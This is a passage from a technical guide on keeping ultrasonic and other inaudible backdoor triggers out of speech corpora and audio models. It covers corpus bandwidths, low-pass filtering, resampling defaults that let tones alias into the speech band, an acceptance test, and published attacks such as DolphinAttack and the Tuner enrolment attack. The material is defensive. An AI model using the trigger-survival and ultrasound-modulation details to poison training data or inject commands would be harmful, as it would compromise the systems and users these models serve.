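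A maintainer cannot assume that MP3 compression always removes everything above 20 kHz. Langman, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the *HiFiTTS-2* speech corpus from 48 kHz MP3 audiobooks and report bandwidths of up to about 22 kHz. They converted the audio to FLAC, a lossless format, so someone who looks only at the published files will not see that they were once MP3s.

### Confirming the ceiling on real files

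Speech recordings often have less bandwidth than their sampling rate allows. Zhang, Saijo and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge*, estimated the real bandwidth of several public corpora. They found this gap in practically all the English clips in Common Voice 11.0 and in about a quarter of LibriTTS, a corpus for speech synthesis. Some LibriTTS clips have a 24 kHz sampling rate but contain nothing above 4 kHz. VCTK, also often used for synthesis, did not have the problem. The researchers take such a gap as a sign that someone converted the file from a lower sampling rate, though an MP3 cutoff would look much the same.

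An empty upper band does not protect a 48 kHz file, because an attacker who gets access after the conversion can still add a 21 kHz tone. This was the situation in the original experiment.

Two published methods for measuring bandwidth are useful starting points. Chen and colleagues divide a recording into overlapping windows of 8,192 samples, about 0.17 seconds at 48 kHz. In each window, they find the highest frequency whose magnitude exceeds 0.5% of the strongest one's (at most 46 decibels weaker). They take the highest value from any window as the recording's bandwidth. For recordings over five minutes, they measure only five random one-minute segments.

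Langman and colleagues average the power spectrum over the first 30 seconds of each audiobook. The bandwidth f_max is the highest frequency within 50 decibels of the spectrum's peak:

f_max = max { f : 10 log₁₀(P(f)/P_peak) ≥ −50 dB }

Both methods sort recordings by quality and would miss many planted tones. The audiobook method examines only the first 30 seconds of a recording. Averaging over those 30 seconds also lowers the measured level of a one-second tone by about 15 decibels. The windowed method is the better choice for a security check, applied to every file in full with a lower threshold.

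At this stage, the measurement is only needed to test the calculated ceiling. If the list of stages gives a ceiling of 16 kHz but even one file contains energy at 19 kHz, the list is wrong or incomplete. An absence of high frequencies doesn't prove that the path blocks them, because speech recorded at 48 kHz often has little energy in the highest bands anyway, as Langman and colleagues note.

A maintainer can check this directly with a test recording. They add faint tones at several known frequencies between 8 and 23 kHz to a harmless clip, submit it the way contributors do, and inspect the samples just before the feature calculation, then the features. Whatever remains of the tones shows what the path can carry. The maintainer then has to delete the clip from the corpus.

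A speech corpus can contain plenty of energy above 20 kHz without any attack if it includes some kinds of synthetic speech. *On-device neural speech synthesis* (2021) describes a system that generates speech at 24 kHz and upsamples it to 48 kHz by linear interpolation. This mirrors the lower half of the spectrum into the upper half and leaves unnaturally strong energy between 20 and 24 kHz. The developers accepted this because people can't hear it.

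### Which corpora and models can pass the tone

Whisper takes 16 kHz audio. Most audio language models do too, since many use the same type of encoder, but designs differ. The preprocessing settings published with a model show the sample rate it uses. Public transcription services are harder to judge, because a service that accepts a 44.1 kHz file may still convert it to 16 kHz internally.

Models that produce audio use a wider range of sampling rates. A neural audio codec is a network that compresses sound into a short sequence of codes and rebuilds the sound from them, and many speech synthesis models generate such codes. Chen and colleagues trained one codec design at 16, 24 and 48 kHz. Langman and colleagues trained a synthesis model called Koel-TTS at 22.05 kHz, while *Spectral Codecs* (2024) describes codecs and synthesis models at 44.1 kHz. The *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement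 Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to build a single model that removes noise and other damage from speech recordings at seven sampling rates from 8 to 48 kHz.

The corpus sampling rates below come mainly from the comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Langman and colleagues. Each cell gives the highest frequency that can reach a model with that input rate if every conversion includes a proper filter.

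| Corpus and distributed form | 16 kHz model (Whisper, most audio language models) | 22.05 or 24 kHz model (Koel-TTS, some codecs) | 44.1 or 48 kHz model (wideband codecs, synthesis, enhancement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, Multilingual LibriSpeech, VoxPopuli: 16 kHz | nothing above 8 kHz | nothing above 8 kHz | nothing above 8 kHz |
| Speech Commands: 16 kHz WAV | nothing above 8 kHz | nothing above 8 kHz | nothing above 8 kHz |
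| LibriTTS, Emilia, YODAS v2: 24 kHz | nothing above 8 kHz | 8–12 kHz | 8–12 kHz |
| YODAS v3: 48 kHz Opus | nothing above 8 kHz | 8–12 kHz | 8–20 kHz |
| Common Voice: MP3, 32 or 48 kHz | nothing above 8 kHz | 8–12 kHz | 8–16 kHz at 32 kHz; above 20 kHz possible at 48 kHz but unlikely at the usual bitrate |
| HiFiTTS-2, wideband version: 44.1 kHz FLAC made from MP3 | nothing above 8 kHz | 8–12 kHz | **above 20 kHz** |
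| VCTK, Unsupervised People's Speech: 48 kHz | nothing above 8 kHz | 8–12 kHz | **above 20 kHz** |

YODAS v3 holds 1.1 million hours of speech from YouTube, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the largest open speech corpus. They put 67.3% of it in their highest bandwidth class, labelled 44.1 kHz. A recording enters that class if it contains anything above 16 kHz, so the label does not imply ultrasonic content. Because the corpus keeps the Opus files as downloaded, a 21 kHz tone in a YouTube upload would not have survived. Someone who redistributes the decoded audio as WAV files could still add such a tone.

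### Three common pipelines

Ultrasonic triggers pose no risk in a pipeline that samples audio at 16 kHz throughout. A typical example is a tutorial for ART, a library for testing machine learning models against attacks, which reads one-second Speech Commands clips at 16 kHz and turns them into spectrograms that extend up to 8 kHz. This pipeline does preserve the 440 Hz tone and the cough that the tutorial uses as backdoor triggers. Sampling at 16 kHz also doesn't remove inaudible triggers within the speech band, such as the one Zhang and colleagues designed for 0 to 8 kHz.

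If a team stores 48 kHz files and converts them during loading, the risk depends on the sample rate set in the software. According to Hugging Face's *common voice* page, its loader decodes each clip and resamples it to the rate declared in the dataset's description, which is 48 kHz in the example. A training script for a 16 kHz model has to request 16 kHz. The ART tutorial does this with one argument to the loading function from librosa, an audio library. The function converts to 22.05 kHz if the argument is missing and keeps the file's own rate if it is set to "None".

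Forgetting to convert the sample rate can also move an ultrasonic tone into the speech band. If a script passes 48 kHz samples to a model that treats them as 16 kHz, each second of audio becomes three and every frequency falls to a third, so a 21 kHz tone becomes a 7 kHz tone. A pretrained model would probably transcribe the slowed speech so badly that someone would investigate, but a small classifier trained from scratch on the same input might perform well enough that nobody notices the mistake.

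The sample rate a loader reports is also poor evidence of which frequencies a file contains. A 32 kHz MP3 loaded at 48 kHz becomes a 48 kHz array with nothing above 16 kHz.

Audio that a team keeps at 44.1 or 48 kHz for speech synthesis or general sound can carry an ultrasonic trigger unless a codec limits the band. How such a trigger would affect a synthesis model is an open question, because the experiments described so far concern models that classify, transcribe or converse.

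A neural codec may remove part of the band. According to *Spectral Codecs*, codecs trained on a mixture of narrow- and wide-bandwidth recordings fail to rebuild frequencies above some threshold, possibly the average bandwidth of their training data. A synthesis model that works from the codec's output might therefore never receive the tone. This effect needs testing before anyone relies on it, because it was not designed as a safeguard and the tone might still affect the codec's internal codes even if the output lacks it.

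The same check applies to the path that live audio takes to the finished model. Koffas and colleagues note that many standard microphones can record between 18 and 22 kHz. But if the app samples at 16 kHz, an ultrasonic trigger will never reach the model through that app. The backdoor would remain in the model and could become usable if another product used the model with wideband input.

### How exposure changes without anyone noticing

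The result of this check applies only to one version of a corpus and one use of it. The English part of Multilingual LibriSpeech, for example, contains 44,700 hours of audiobooks sampled at 16 kHz, so it can't contain frequencies above 8 kHz. To build HiFiTTS-2, Langman and colleagues took its list of recordings, downloaded the original 48 kHz files from the audiobook site LibriVox and produced 31,700 hours at 44.1 kHz. *Spectral Codecs* did the same for 12,800 hours and kept only recordings with a bandwidth of at least 16 kHz. If someone had planted a 21 kHz tone in a LibriVox original, and the site's MP3 encoding had preserved it, the 16 kHz corpus would have been harmless for years. The tone would have reappeared in the wideband version, in recordings that many teams already considered well tested.

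Researchers also reuse corpora in ways their collectors did not plan. Common Voice 25.0 is intended for speech recognition, which usually uses audio sampled at 16 kHz. But *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025) lists Common Voice among the training data for the 2025 enhancement challenge, whose models had to accept audio sampled at up to 48 kHz.

Additions to a corpus may be more exposed than the corpus itself. Mozilla Foundation's *guidance for splinter datasets on mcv* advises people who build companion datasets for Common Voice to record at 48 kHz, preferably as WAV, partly so that the data also suits speech synthesis. This is sensible for audio quality, but these files lack the accidental protection that MP3 compression gives the main collection. Common Voice itself is also growing: *Release live*, the announcement of version 26.0, reports 598 more hours of scripted speech.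 A change to the server's settings between releases would affect only the new clips.

A maintainer can guard against most of these changes by recording the ceiling together with the corpus version, the loader version and the intended input rate. The training script should set the sampling rate explicitly and stop if an array arrives at any other rate. A new release, a new source of recordings or a model with a higher input rate requires a new check, starting with the test recording.

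## Removing the ultrasonic band by filtering and resampling

If a pipeline can carry an ultrasonic tone, a maintainer can lower the highest frequency it keeps. One way is to run every file through a low-pass filter, which weakens everything above a chosen frequency. Another is to resample the corpus to 16 kHz, which includes such a filter if the software does it properly. Neither method requires knowing the trigger or the target label. Koffas and colleagues suggested a low-pass filter against their own attack but tested no defence.

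### How much a filter weakens the tone

Three properties describe a low-pass filter. The cutoff is the frequency where the filter begins to take effect, usually defined as the point where it halves the power. The transition band is the range above the cutoff where attenuation grows with frequency. The stopband attenuation is how much the filter reduces frequencies above the transition band. Every 20 decibels (dB) of attenuation divides the amplitude by ten.

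The Butterworth filter is a common design whose attenuation keeps growing with frequency. For a sixth-order Butterworth filter with cutoff f_c, the attenuation at frequency f is

A(f) = 10 log₁₀(1 + (f/f_c)¹²) dB.

The exponent is twice the order, so a higher order gives a steeper filter. For a 21 kHz tone and a 3.8 kHz cutoff, f/f_c is 5.53. A sixth-order filter raises this ratio to the twelfth power, which is about 811 million, or 89 dB of attenuation.

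| Cutoff | Attenuation at 21 kHz, by the formula | Amplitude left | Typical digital version at 48 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 kHz | 89 dB | about 1/28,000 | 156 dB |
| 8 kHz | 50 dB | about 1/330 | 113 dB |
| 18 kHz | 8.7 dB | more than 1/3 | 38 dB |

The formula describes an analogue filter. The usual digital version compresses the whole frequency axis into the range below the Nyquist limit, so it attenuates more near that limit. Its attenuation can be calculated by replacing f/f_c with tan(πf/s)/tan(πf_c/s), where s is the sampling rate. The largest values in the last column are theoretical, because rounding errors in the audio exceed the remaining ultrasonic signal long before attenuation reaches 156 dB.

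By the formula, an 18 kHz cutoff does little at 21 kHz, which still lies in the transition band. Reaching 60 dB there would take a Butterworth filter of order 45. A team that wants to keep everything up to 18 kHz should use a different design, in which each output sample is a weighted sum of neighbouring input samples. At a 48 kHz sampling rate, Kaiser's formula gives about 120 weights for a filter that passes frequencies below 18 kHz and weakens those above 20 kHz by 80 dB. The weights span 2.5 milliseconds of audio, and applying them to an offline corpus takes very little computation.

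Filtering alone may not remove the tone from the model's features if the model still receives wideband audio. The filter weakens the tone and the background noise around it equally, so their ratio, which determines how much the tone stands out in the logarithmic features, stays the same. The tone disappears from the features only when it falls below some fixed floor, such as the rounding noise of a 16-bit file.

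If a tone starts 40 dB below the loudest level a 44.1 kHz file can hold, a filter that weakens it by 50 dB leaves it at −90 dB. The rounding noise in the top mel band of the earlier example is at about −106 dB, so the tone still stands out by 16 dB in an otherwise empty band. With 89 dB of attenuation, it would be 23 dB below the rounding noise. That noise is even lower if the software stores the filtered audio as floating-point numbers. Lowering the sampling rate avoids this problem because the model then has no bands where an ultrasonic tone could appear at its true frequency.

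### What each cutoff removes from speech

A cutoff near 4 kHz removes sounds that help listeners understand speech. *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* (2025), a paper on eavesdropping, cites earlier work in which removing everything above 4 kHz reduced intelligibility by about 10%. The cutoff affects some sounds more than others. *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* (2025), on recovering speech from the sensors in a computer mouse, puts the characteristic frequencies of f, s and th above 4 kHz and adds that these sounds are quieter than average. The radar paper instead places s among the consonants concentrated around 2 kHz, but the mouse paper's account fits the hiss of an "s" better. *WaLi* (2025), which recovers speech from pressure sensors in ventilation systems, also treats high-frequency fricatives (hissing consonants) as critical to intelligibility.

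Listeners can often guess a missing consonant from the rest of the sentence. A corpus of names or isolated words lacks that context, so a 4 kHz cutoff probably harms it more than the 10% figure suggests.

An 8 kHz cutoff does little harm to a speech recogniser, since most recognisers already use audio sampled at 16 kHz. In *SpectralBridge*, Polezhaev, Anjum and Gormish (2026) consider that rate reasonable for speech, because much of the linguistic information lies below 8 kHz, but object to it for general audio. Bells, cymbals, insects, tape hiss, the brightness of a music mix and part of the sibilance in a voice often depend on higher frequencies. A speech synthesis team would notice the difference too, because its model can only reproduce the band it learned from.

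A steep low-pass filter with a cutoff of 18 kHz removes almost no speech content. This suits speech synthesis corpora sampled at 44.1 or 48 kHz, but part of the near-ultrasonic band may remain in the filter's transition region.

### Resampling as filtering followed by discarding

To convert 48 kHz audio to 16 kHz, a program first removes everything above 8 kHz and then keeps every third sample. Polezhaev and colleagues describe the same two steps for 32 kHz audio, where the program keeps every second sample. The ratio of 44.1 kHz to 16 kHz is 441 to 160, so most of the new samples fall between old ones. The program calculates their values from the surrounding samples and applies the low-pass filter in the same calculation.

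After a good conversion, two recordings that differ only above 8 kHz give the model practically the same input. Polezhaev and colleagues showed how this affects Audio Flamingo Next, an audio language model that takes 16 kHz audio. They made pairs of clips from the same recording, adding the 8 to 16 kHz band of a target sound, such as a bell or an insect, to one clip and the same band of a non-target sound, with matched energy, to the other. They then asked the model whether the target was present.

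The unmodified model achieved a balanced accuracy of 51.3%, where guessing gives 50%. After fine-tuning on other questions that included high-frequency audio, it scored 51.2% when it received only the lower band. A version that also received the upper band, shifted down into the model's range, reached 69.7%. This supports the main assumption behind filtering before training, that a model cannot learn to use a band it never receives, although the experiment did not test a backdoor. Add-ons like this one also raise the highest audio frequency that a model with a 16 kHz sampling rate can use. Here the new limit is 16 kHz, which is still too low for a true ultrasonic tone.

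### What happens without the filter

If a program keeps every third sample of a 48 kHz file and skips the filter, a 21 kHz tone comes through at full strength. By the aliasing rule given earlier, it turns into a 5 kHz tone:

cos(2π · 21 · 3m/48) = cos(2π · 21m/16) = cos(2π · 5m/16), for kept sample number m.

The same happens to every ultrasonic frequency in the file. Frequencies from 20 to 24 kHz move to between 4 and 8 kHz, within the range of consonant sounds. Nothing in the resulting 16 kHz file shows that the tone is false, and filtering at 8 kHz afterward does not remove it. People can hear the tone unless it is faint, but few teams listen to a whole corpus again after converting it.

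This fault can make a 16 kHz model vulnerable to ultrasonic triggers, even though such models are usually assumed to be immune. If both the training loader and the finished product discard samples without filtering first, an ultrasonic tone becomes the same 5 kHz tone in both places and can set off the backdoor. If only the training loader has the fault, the model may still learn a backdoor, but one that responds to an audible 5 kHz tone.

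Pohlhausen and Bitzer (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy of Low-Frequency Speech Signals*, measured how much information a model can extract from folded frequencies, to find out whether very low sampling rates protect the privacy of recorded conversations. They trained speech recognisers on 360 hours of LibriSpeech reduced to 1,600, 800, 500 or 320 samples per second, with and without an anti-aliasing filter. Before training, they converted all the audio back to 16 kHz so that the models could stay the same.

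With the filter, the word error rate on clean recordings rose from 8.9% at 1,600 samples per second to 86.9% at 320. Without it, the error rate was significantly lower at all four rates, though the paper shows the unfiltered results only as a chart. A second kind of model, which only detects whether someone is speaking, did much better with the folded frequencies at 320 samples per second, but about the same or slightly worse with them at the higher rates.

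At the lowest sampling rate, aliasing overlaid fifty slices of the spectrum, and the recognisers still extracted words from the result. A single folded tone is a far simpler pattern. Pohlhausen and Bitzer did not plant any triggers, but their results suggest that a trigger would still be usable after aliasing.

### What common libraries do by default

Most of the standard functions filter properly, but at least one popular function does not.

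| Function | Default method | Filter before discarding samples? |
|---|---|---|
| librosa, `resample` | high-quality band-limited interpolation | yes |
| torchaudio, `resample` | short band-limited interpolation | yes, with a wide transition band |
| SciPy, `decimate` | eighth-order Chebyshev filter | yes |
| pydub, `set_frame_rate` | linear interpolation | no |
| Taking every third element of an array | none | no |

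A user can also switch off the protection against aliasing. librosa's documentation warns of possible aliasing with four of its optional resampling methods: `soxr_qq`, `polyphase`, `linear` and `zero_order_hold`. Some of these are very fast, which makes them tempting for a large corpus. SciPy's `decimate` filters the signal before downsampling it, so it is a safe replacement for taking every third element by hand.

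In *Audio Resampling*, a torchaudio tutorial, Chen and Hira resample a tone of steadily rising pitch from 48 to 32 kHz. With the default settings, the spectrogram shows a faint reflection where frequencies above 16 kHz have folded back. A longer filter reduces the reflection but requires more computation, while a lower cutoff reduces it but loses some high frequencies.

The reflection matters less when resampling to 16 kHz than to 32 kHz. Calculations from torchaudio's default settings show that resampling to 16 kHz attenuates a 21 kHz tone by more than 80 dB. Resampling to 32 kHz attenuates an 18 kHz tone by only about 17 dB, and the tone reappears at 14 kHz. A team that stores its corpus at 32 kHz should therefore choose a longer filter.

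The exception in the table is pydub, a Python library for editing audio. In the source code distributed by Debian, a Linux distribution, its `set_frame_rate` method calls `ratecv` from Python's old `audioop` module without passing any filter settings. Python's *audioop* documentation mentions a simple digital filter whose two weights default to 1 and 0, which leaves every sample unchanged. In a Python replacement for the module, also in Debian, converting from 48 to 16 kHz keeps every third sample unchanged. Converting from 44.1 to 16 kHz uses linear interpolation, which would weaken a 21 kHz tone by only about 7 dB and shift it to 5 kHz.

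Such faults can go unnoticed in widely used software. According to a bug report at GNOME (2008), the standard resampling component of GStreamer, a media framework, did not filter when it lowered the sampling rate. A developer confirmed this and recommended other components until it was fixed. Old corpora may have passed through tools like this, and you can't tell from their current file format.

### The click at the start of the tone

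The faint click that Koffas and colleagues heard at high volume points to a part of the trigger that is harder to filter out. A 21 kHz tone that starts abruptly also has weak energy at lower frequencies, extending down through the speech band. An 8 kHz filter removes the peak at 21 kHz but passes the energy below 8 kHz.

How much of the onset energy passes through the filter depends on where in its cycle the tone starts. For a 21 kHz tone in a 44.1 kHz file, the calculated onset energy below 8 kHz is roughly 35 to 60 dB lower than the steady tone's energy in one 25-millisecond frame. Background noise in an ordinary recording will usually mask this trace. In a clip that begins with digital silence, taking the logarithm could make it visible in one or two frames. Even a tone that fills the whole clip can leave a trace, because most filters treat the time before the first sample as silence.

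Neither Koffas and colleagues nor the other studies described so far tested whether a model can learn from this trace. A simple experiment would be to poison a corpus with an abrupt tone, filter every training clip, train a model and measure the attack success rate on test clips passed through the same filter. A control model trained on unpoisoned clips would give the baseline. A trace confined to a frame or two would probably make a poor trigger, since even full-strength 20-millisecond tones were hard to learn from 20 clips.

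### A 3.8 kHz filter against five triggers

*Bloodroot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures what a low-pass filter does to backdoors. Its main subject is a new trigger, an audio watermark, which is a faint pattern that a neural network called AudioSeal adds to a recording, normally so that the owner can identify it later. AudioSeal's designers meant the watermark to survive resampling, compression, noise and equalisation, which are also the things most likely to destroy a trigger by accident. The researchers used AudioSeal in its original form, with the watermark amplified, and in a version they had fine-tuned for the attack.

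The three older triggers used for comparison were PBSM and JingleBack, which alter qualities such as pitch and timbre, and the "Ultrasonic" tone. In each case, 1% of the training recordings were poisoned. The target label for Speech Commands was "left".

They then applied a sixth-order Butterworth filter with a 3.8 kHz cutoff to the test inputs only. The attack success rates without the filter match their results for ten words and ResNet-18, a convolutional network, so the clean accuracies below are from that setting:

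| Trigger | Clean accuracy, no filter | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBSM | 94.74% | 92.62% | 9.52% |
| JingleBack | 94.55% | 90.52% | 5.14% |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 94.20% | 97.26% | 1.28% |
| Watermark | 95.01% | 95.09% | 44.58% |
| Fine-tuned watermark | 94.82% | 93.85% | 53.49% |

The tone almost stopped working as a trigger, with a success rate of 1.28%. If the test excluded clips of the word "left", that is close to the rate for a model with no backdoor, which at 94% accuracy would still mislabel somewhat under 1% of the other clips as "left". Both watermarks still worked on about half the inputs.

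Chen and colleagues do not report clean accuracy with the filter in place, so the filter's effect on it is unknown. The loss could be considerable, because the network was trained on unfiltered speech and then had to recognise words without their high-frequency consonant sounds. The drop in attack success for PBSM and JingleBack may be partly due to the model getting more words wrong in general.

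Here too, the tone may not really have been at 21 kHz. The paper gives neither its frequency nor a sampling rate, and Speech Commands is a 16 kHz collection. The researchers write that this trigger causes noticeable distortions, and it scored 0.815 on STOI, an intelligibility measure on which an unchanged recording scores 1. STOI ignores frequencies above about 5 kHz, so a real 21 kHz tone could hardly have affected it. If the tone was in fact at 5 kHz, a digital version of the filter at 16 kHz would have weakened it by only about 25 dB. In that case, the experiment is good evidence that a low-pass filter can disable a high tone at inference. The case against a true 21 kHz tone rests mainly on the arithmetic above.

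### Before training, at inference or both

Chen and colleagues filtered only at inference, which is weaker than filtering the training data. The backdoor stays in the model's weights, and the filter only stops the trigger from reaching the model. Filtering at inference is still worthwhile for a deployed model that can't be retrained quickly.

If the maintainer filters before training, the model never receives the tone and can't learn to associate it with the target label, although a trace of its onset may remain. The false labels also remain. In the opening example, 80 of the 37,300 clips would still be labeled "on" when the speaker says something else. That is too few to hurt accuracy much, but filtering removes the tone, which is the easiest way to find those clips. A maintainer should keep the unfiltered originals and search them first, since a planted tone also identifies a contributor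 whose other recordings are suspect.

| Where the filter is | Can the model learn the tone? | Can the tone reach the model in use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training only | no | yes, but it has no learned meaning | live audio contains a band the model has never received |
| At inference only | yes | no, as long as every input passes the filter | the backdoor remains in the weights |
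| Both | no | no | false labels and any onset trace remain |

Using the same filter in training and in use also protects accuracy. In an extreme case tested by Pohlhausen and Bitzer, a recogniser had a word error rate of 2.34% on clean recordings at the full 16 kHz. The rate rose to 45.99% when they removed everything above 800 Hz from the test recordings only. With a recogniser trained on audio with the same limit, it was 8.90%. An 8 kHz cutoff would harm speech recognition far less, but a team that chooses 4 kHz should also train with it.

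Koffas and colleagues raise two practical objections to filtering. A software filter adds computation that a device with strict timing may not have time for, and a hardware filter may remove frequencies that another application on the device needs, such as music classification. Neither objection applies to a corpus, because the maintainer has to filter it only once and can keep the originals. The computation is also small on a server. In Chen and Hira's benchmarks, torchaudio resampled one second of audio in less than 2 milliseconds, even with a long filter.

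Filtering does nothing against a trigger that was in the speech band from the start, whether a watermark or a room echo.

### An acceptance test for the real pipeline

A function's documentation doesn't prove that a particular pipeline filters correctly, because a configuration file may select another method or an earlier stage may already have folded the tone. The test recording described for checking the ceiling shows which frequencies get through. With a second copy of the clip, the same idea can measure how much of a tone remains:

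1. Take a clean speech clip at the highest sampling rate the pipeline accepts, and make a copy with a steady 21 kHz tone at 20 dB below full scale.
2. Run both files through the real pipeline, with the production settings, up to the samples that enter the feature calculation.
3. Subtract one output from the other, sample by sample. The speech cancels, and what is left comes from the tone.
4. Measure the difference at 21 kHz, if the output can still hold that frequency, and at the frequency to which the tone would fold. For 16 kHz output, that is 5 kHz.
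5. Repeat with tones across the band to be removed, for example at 18, 19, 20, 22 and 23 kHz, and with a tone that starts abruptly in the middle of the clip.

The result usually points to the cause:

| What remains | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Tone at 21 kHz, full strength | no filter, and the sampling rate is still high |
| Tone at 5 kHz, full strength | samples discarded without a filter |
| Tone at 5 kHz, much weaker | a filter that is too gentle, or interpolation without one |
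| A brief burst at the onset only | the click |
| Nothing above the rounding noise | the filter works at this frequency |

A reduction of 80 dB is a sensible pass mark for 16-bit audio, though this is a judgement rather than an established standard. It brings the test tone to −100 dB, just below the total rounding noise, which is about −98 dB relative to a full-scale tone. For a model that still receives wideband audio, the maintainer should also compare the log mel values of the two outputs, because a tone below the total noise level can still be detectable in a narrow, nearly empty band.

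Two common processing steps can spoil the subtraction. If the pipeline adjusts each file to a standard loudness, the tone may change the volume of the whole clip, so the speech no longer cancels. The tester can switch the adjustment off for the measurement or match the two levels afterwards. A lossy codec makes slightly different errors in the two files, so the tester should look for a narrow peak at the expected frequency and ignore the broad residue around it.

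The test must be run separately on the training loader and the live input path, since different teams often write them with different libraries. An app's conversion function may filter poorly even when the corpus was converted with the best method available. A library upgrade can also change a default without any change to the team's own code, so the two short files and the expected numbers should be part of the pipeline's automatic checks, where a failure can stop a training run before the model receives any audio.

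## Inaudible triggers that remain after band-limiting

A proper 8 kHz band limit prevents a planted 21 kHz tone from reaching the model, but many patterns that people fail to notice lie below 8 kHz and pass through. Background noise can mask a faint pattern, and few listeners would object to a slight echo or to a delay of a few milliseconds in part of a voice.

The guarantee also applies only after the audio is digitized. A microphone can turn ultrasound in a room into speech-band sound, and a later filter lets it through with the speech.

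### How a microphone moves ultrasound into the speech band

An ideal microphone produces a voltage proportional to the sound pressure. Real microphones deviate slightly from this, and the deviation grows with the strength of the sound. If s is the incoming sound and a₁ and a₂ are constants of the microphone, a good first approximation is

output = a₁s + a₂s².

Suppose an attacker takes a low-frequency signal m(t), such as a spoken command, and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f. Engineers call this amplitude modulation:

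s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft).

All the energy of s lies close to f, so if f is high enough nobody in the room hears anything. Because cos²x = ½ + ½ cos 2x, the squared term in the microphone's output is

a₂s² = (a₂/2)(1 + m)² + (a₂/2)(1 + m)² cos(4πft).

The second part lies around twice the tone's frequency. The low-pass filter in front of the converter removes it, together with a₁s. What remains is

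(a₂/2)(1 + m)² = a₂/2 + a₂m + a₂m²/2.

The constant a₂/2 is silent. The term a₂m is a copy of the attacker's signal at its original frequencies, which are in the speech band if the signal is a spoken command. The microphone and its amplifier produce this copy, so it is already present when the signal reaches the first filter. An app that samples at 16 kHz therefore blocks a plain ultrasonic tone but not the signal modulated onto one.

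This effect does not help the tone used by Koffas and colleagues. In the same formula, a steady 21 kHz tone has m = 0, so its square consists of a constant and a 42 kHz tone. If someone speaks at the same time, the squared term also contains the product of the speech and the tone, which lies between 13 and 29 kHz for speech up to 8 kHz. The tone therefore adds nothing to the speech band except a brief disturbance when it starts or stops.

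In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and Yan (2017) used the effect to send silent commands to Siri, Google Now, Alexa and other assistants. The commands started a FaceTime call on an iPhone and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. The assistants, none of which contained a backdoor, carried out the commands because their microphones had recorded what amounted to ordinary speech. According to the survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), the researchers later extended the range from 1.7 to 19.8 metres.

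The survey also describes an ultrasonic system called "BackDoor", whose name can confuse anyone searching the literature because the system is unrelated to hidden behaviour in a trained model. It plays two ultrasonic tones at once, and the microphone's squared term produces a tone at the difference between their frequencies. Its designers used this to transmit data to a nearby microphone.

The term a₂m²/2 is distortion, which matters to both attackers and defenders. If m is a single tone of strength M, where M is at most 1, the distortion adds a tone at twice the frequency, with M/4 times the amplitude of the copy. If m is speech, every pair of frequencies in it also produces their sum and difference. Because m² is never negative, it rises and falls with the loudness of the voice, several times a second. This adds energy below about 50 Hz, where normal speech has very little.

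### Training clips that imitate a microphone recording

To combine this effect with a backdoor, an attacker has to match the trigger in the training clips to the distorted copy that the microphone produces, because the model doesn't receive the ultrasonic sound in the room. If the attacker put the ultrasonic signal itself into the training clips, a model with 16 kHz input would never learn it.

*The Silent Manipulator* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) solves this by poisoning the training clips with the copy. According to Bartolini and colleagues, the triggers in the training data match what a microphone records when someone plays a chosen ultrasonic signal nearby, and are not themselves ultrasonic. The attacker therefore has to model the distortion in advance, so that the trigger in the clips resembles the one a real microphone will later record.

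Unlike the 21 kHz tone, this trigger is in the speech band of the recording, so an 8 kHz filter doesn't remove it, but a reviewer with headphones may well hear it. Only the later attack in the room is inaudible. If the attacker makes the trigger in the recording faint enough for a reviewer to miss, the model also has less to learn from.

Testing a suspect model doesn't require ultrasonic equipment, because the model receives only the recorded copy of the trigger. A tester who has a candidate trigger from a suspicious clip can digitally add it to clean clips and count how often the model's output changes.

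### An attack on enrolment instead of training

A maintainer can keep a corpus clean and still face a related attack later. Speaker recognition systems work in three stages. First, developers train a network on recordings of many people. A new user then enrols by speaking a few sentences, which the network turns into a voiceprint (a list of numbers that describes the voice). At recognition, the system compares a new recording with the stored voiceprint and accepts the speaker if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

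*Enrollment-stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound* (Li, Ze and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called Tuner, which plays modulated ultrasound while the legitimate user enrols. The microphone adds the attacker's signal to the user's voice, and the system stores a voiceprint that resembles both. Later it accepts the attacker's signal as well as the user's voice. Because the network's weights never change, deleting the voiceprint and enrolling again should remove the backdoor, provided nobody repeats the attack.

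The researchers first tried a simpler attack, sending a recording of the victim's own voice by ultrasound to a system that already had the victim's voiceprint, but it failed. On four networks, the average similarity to the real voiceprint was only 0.24 to 0.32, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 when a normal loudspeaker played the same recordings. The distortion described above changes a voice's pitch pattern, so a speaker recogniser can no longer identify the person, although speech recognisers can still make out the words. Tuner therefore uses a combination of a few simple tones, which the distortion damages less.

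In digital tests with twelve speakers from two public collections, the attacker passed verification in 95.9% of attempts on average, and the real user in 97.2%. In tests with real ultrasound in three rooms, the attacker's rate never fell below 91.7%. A signal designed on a small network passed verification only 41% of the time against one much larger network, which had 317 million parameters.

Li and colleagues also measured how signal processing affects the attack. The figures below are for verification on one network. Without any attack, the same system accepted the attacker's signal 0% of the time.

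| Processing of the recording | Attacker accepted | User accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| MP3 compression | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| Reduction from 16 to 8 bits | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Band-pass filter, cutoffs from 4 to 8 kHz | 91.5–97.6% | 98.9% |
| Downsampling to 30–90% of the rate, then back | 89.2–98.4% | 98.3% |
| Median filter, sizes 3 to 9 | 65.8–78.6% | 99.2% |
| Median filter that the attacker had prepared for | 84.3–93.7% | 99.2–100% |

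The strongest downsampling reduced the rate from 16 kHz to 4.8 kHz, which keeps only frequencies up to 2.4 kHz. The attacker still passed 97.9% of the time. A filter can remove little of the attack at this stage, because Tuner acts mainly on frequencies from 0 to 4 kHz and the ultrasound never reached the file. The median filter replaces each sample with the middle value of its neighbours, which disturbs a sum of pure tones more than the other methods do. Its advantage shrank once the attacker designed the signal to account for it.

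### Detecting ultrasound after the microphone has converted it

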